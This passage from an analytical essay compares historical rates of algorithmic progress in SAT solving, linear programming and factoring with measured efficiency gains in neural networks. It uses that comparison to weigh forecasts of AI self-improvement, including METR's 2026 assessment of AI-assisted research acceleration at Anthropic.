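The older series mostly favour Hanson. Outside simulation, steps of at least three years that needed new methods or code came about once every 28 years per series, and rivals caught up fairly quickly. MiniSat included Chaff's main ideas within two years. Even in commercial software, where companies keep their code secret, Gurobi's first release was about as fast as CPLEX was at the time, although the same person had founded both companies. But human researchers produced nearly all of this progress, and they couldn't use a better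 SAT solver to make themselves smarter. Yudkowsky objects that such comparisons work well when the new case resembles the old ones, but badly when it differs from them in the respect that matters.

### Why algorithms and hardware seem to improve together

Hanson saw an early draft of Grace's survey and was puzzled that algorithms and computer chips had improved by similar amounts, as he wrote on Overcoming Bias in 2013. The gains were similar even though huge companies with closely coordinated research make chips, while algorithms come from many small groups that watch and copy one another.

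Hanson's preferred answer was that hardware drives both. Researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore without fast computers, so each new generation of machines lets them test more. A few days later he added a variant, in which people already know better algorithms but can't use them until machines are large enough to make the overhead worthwhile.

The two versions predict different results on old computers. An algorithm found by testing ideas on fast machines may still run well on slow ones, while one that needed larger machines to be useful should do badly there. In the Time Leap Challenge, recent SAT solvers clearly beat the old ones even on the 1999 computer, so at least some of the gain did not depend on a modern machine.

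Both versions predict that algorithms will improve more slowly when hardware does. Individual processor cores had almost stopped getting faster by 2013, while the number of cores kept growing, so Hanson expected slower gains for algorithms that work one step at a time and continued gains for those that run in parallel. Linear programming fits this prediction well. By Bixby's account, its standard methods hardly improved for at least a decade after 2004, and some of the recent progress has come from methods suited to graphics processors. SAT solvers fit the prediction less clearly. On the anniversary formulas, the number solved by the best solvers rose by about 190 a year from 2001 to 2008 and about 65 a year from then until 2022, but the remaining formulas were also harder, so ordinary diminishing returns would produce the same pattern.

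Another explanation is that both kinds of progress follow research effort. Demand for computing pays for both chip designers and people who write solvers. If so, algorithms should improve while people work on them and stall when people lose interest, whether or not chips are getting faster. The factoring record is consistent with this, since it stood still for ten years after 2009 while hardware improved.

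The third possibility is that the match comes from the choice of examples. Hanson's examples include Grötschel's production plan and a case on systems of linear equations, in which hardware contributed a factor of 10,000 and software a factor of 1 million. People reported these cases because the algorithms had improved so much. In Sherry and Thompson's broader survey, rates of improvement ranged from almost nothing to more than 1,000 percent a year, so there is no common rate to explain.

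Hanson's standard for a match was also loose, since he described algorithms as improving at a rate "well within a factor of two" of hardware's. If hardware becomes 1,000 times faster, algorithms with growth rates in that range could improve by anywhere from 32 times to a million times. Selection and this loose standard probably explain most of the coincidence, though hardware surely helps researchers test ideas.

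If progress in algorithms depends on hardware, an AI that tries to improve itself by rewriting its own code on fixed chips will soon find few further gains, as Hanson pointed out. If it depends on research effort, a large number of AIs doing research could speed it up.

### From solvers to forecasts

Ajeya Cotra used Grace's numbers in an influential 2020 forecast for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then projected when someone could afford it. Better algorithms reduce this computation over time, so Cotra also had to estimate its halving time, the number of years it takes to fall by half. Cotra started with the halving times in Grace's survey and in Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, but chose a longer one, partly because researchers aim their work at the benchmarks.

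The result depends heavily on this choice. Over thirty years, halving the requirement every three years reduces it about a thousandfold, while halving it every 16 months reduces it about six-millionfold. Cotra's median date was around 2050. In an essay on software progress, the research group Epoch AI reports the criticism that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress.

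On the figures Grace had, integer programming solvers took about one year to halve their solving times. A SAT solver that gets 5 to 15 percent faster each year takes between five and 14 years. These problems are all narrow, and Grace's survey doesn't show which is more like general intelligence, so it doesn't give a basis for choosing between the halving times.

The goal in these series is also fixed in advance, so a factoring program from 2026 does the same job as one from 1996 with less computation. Much of the progress in AI comes from doing things that earlier systems could not feasibly do, and a halving time for an old task doesn't measure that. In 2013 Grace found steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy across several kinds of machine learning, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. Neural networks soon transformed most of these fields.

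Grace had good data on speed but almost none on research effort, which is the most serious gap for arguments about self-improvement. Suppose an algorithm becomes 32 times faster, which is five doublings. If total research on it quadrupled over the same period (two doublings), r is 2.5 and the simple model predicts an explosion. If total research grew a thousandfold (ten doublings), r is 0.5 and the model predicts a slowdown. Without data on effort, the same speedup is compatible with either prediction.

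### Measurements in neural networks

Forecasters no longer need to infer the rate of algorithmic progress in AI from SAT or factoring, because it has been measured directly. In the first well-known measurement, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the computation needed to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving roughly every 16 months. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had grown 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months.

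That second estimate came from comparing hundreds of published models, which differ in many ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of the gain by removing modern improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of the improvements each reduced the computation needed by less than half, and their combined gain fell far short of 22,000-fold.

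They then trained networks of several sizes to see whether the gains grew. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older type of network that it replaced from 2017, was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extending these trends to the computation used in 2023 gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
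|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Progress in language models would then be much less even than in the smooth estimates. The transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the amount of computation used in 2017. Total progress averages 2.1-fold a year, so that step equalled almost six years of average progress. It counts as a jump if the threshold is three years of progress but not if it is ten, much like the largest steps in SAT and integer programming. The advantage then grew as developers trained larger models, as the number field sieve's did with longer numbers.

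The breakdown depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a large 2023 training run. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference in growth rates by 25 percent, but nobody has trained an LSTM at the largest scale to check. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, a gap that better training data might explain.

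For small training runs, the gain from algorithms was about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's Law would give in ten years. On a logarithmic scale, that is 86 percent of the hardware gain, which is within the range Grace gave for other problems. For training runs at the scale of 2023, the gain from algorithms is more than twice the hardware gain, again on a logarithmic scale. So whether AI fits the older pattern depends on the size of the training run.

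Whether there is any progress at all can depend on the comparison. Many recent transformers use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each word. A series of ever larger models of this kind gets 63 percent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold because the algorithm hasn't changed.

Other estimates that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and it attributes much of the gain to better training data. Estimates can also agree closely while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that imply halving times of six to eight months, and points out that two concern the computation needed to train a model and the third the computation needed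 to run one.

These findings support opposite conclusions about self-improvement. Earlier estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year. If the true figure is ten, r roughly doubles, and an explosion looks more likely. But if much of the gain came from training larger models, research alone did not produce it, and AI researchers could not repeat it without more chips. Epoch's essay concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had thought, though still possible. Data could be another constraint, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of training data would slow an explosion without stopping it.

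### When AI does part of the research

Grace warned in 2013 that past rates might not hold once AI could do research, because there would be more and better researchers, with more money behind them. AI systems have since contributed to two of the older series, by writing a SAT solver that beat the 2025 competition winner and by helping with the factoring records of 2026. The best evidence on AI research itself comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen staff and reviewing internal data.

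METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

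Other analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Possible reasons for this lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The factor also depends on the index, just as measured progress in chess depends on the rating scale.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

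Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is still better suited to the question than any rate from SAT solving or factoring, because it concerns AI R&D, the activity that would have to speed itself up.

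AI can speed up one part of research far more than the whole. Anthropic reported that its staff were producing about eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this need not mean eight times as much research, because research also needs computing power and good ideas. He argued that researchers can test more ideas but may not find good ones any more often. Not all of his colleagues agree with him. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster while the rest stays the same, the whole job gets only 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast coding would at most double the pace.

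METR did not find a bottleneck of this kind that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this to mean that AI might be fully able to improve itself in less than a year if current trends continue. That conclusion goes well beyond what one year of data can support, because a one-time doubling in pace and the start of a continuing acceleration would look almost the same so far. To tell them apart, METR would need to see whether the pace rises again as the models improve.

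Neither possibility requires a jump. If Anthropic's models improved steadily at twice the old pace, they would be three years ahead of the earlier trend after three years, even if no single release had stood out.
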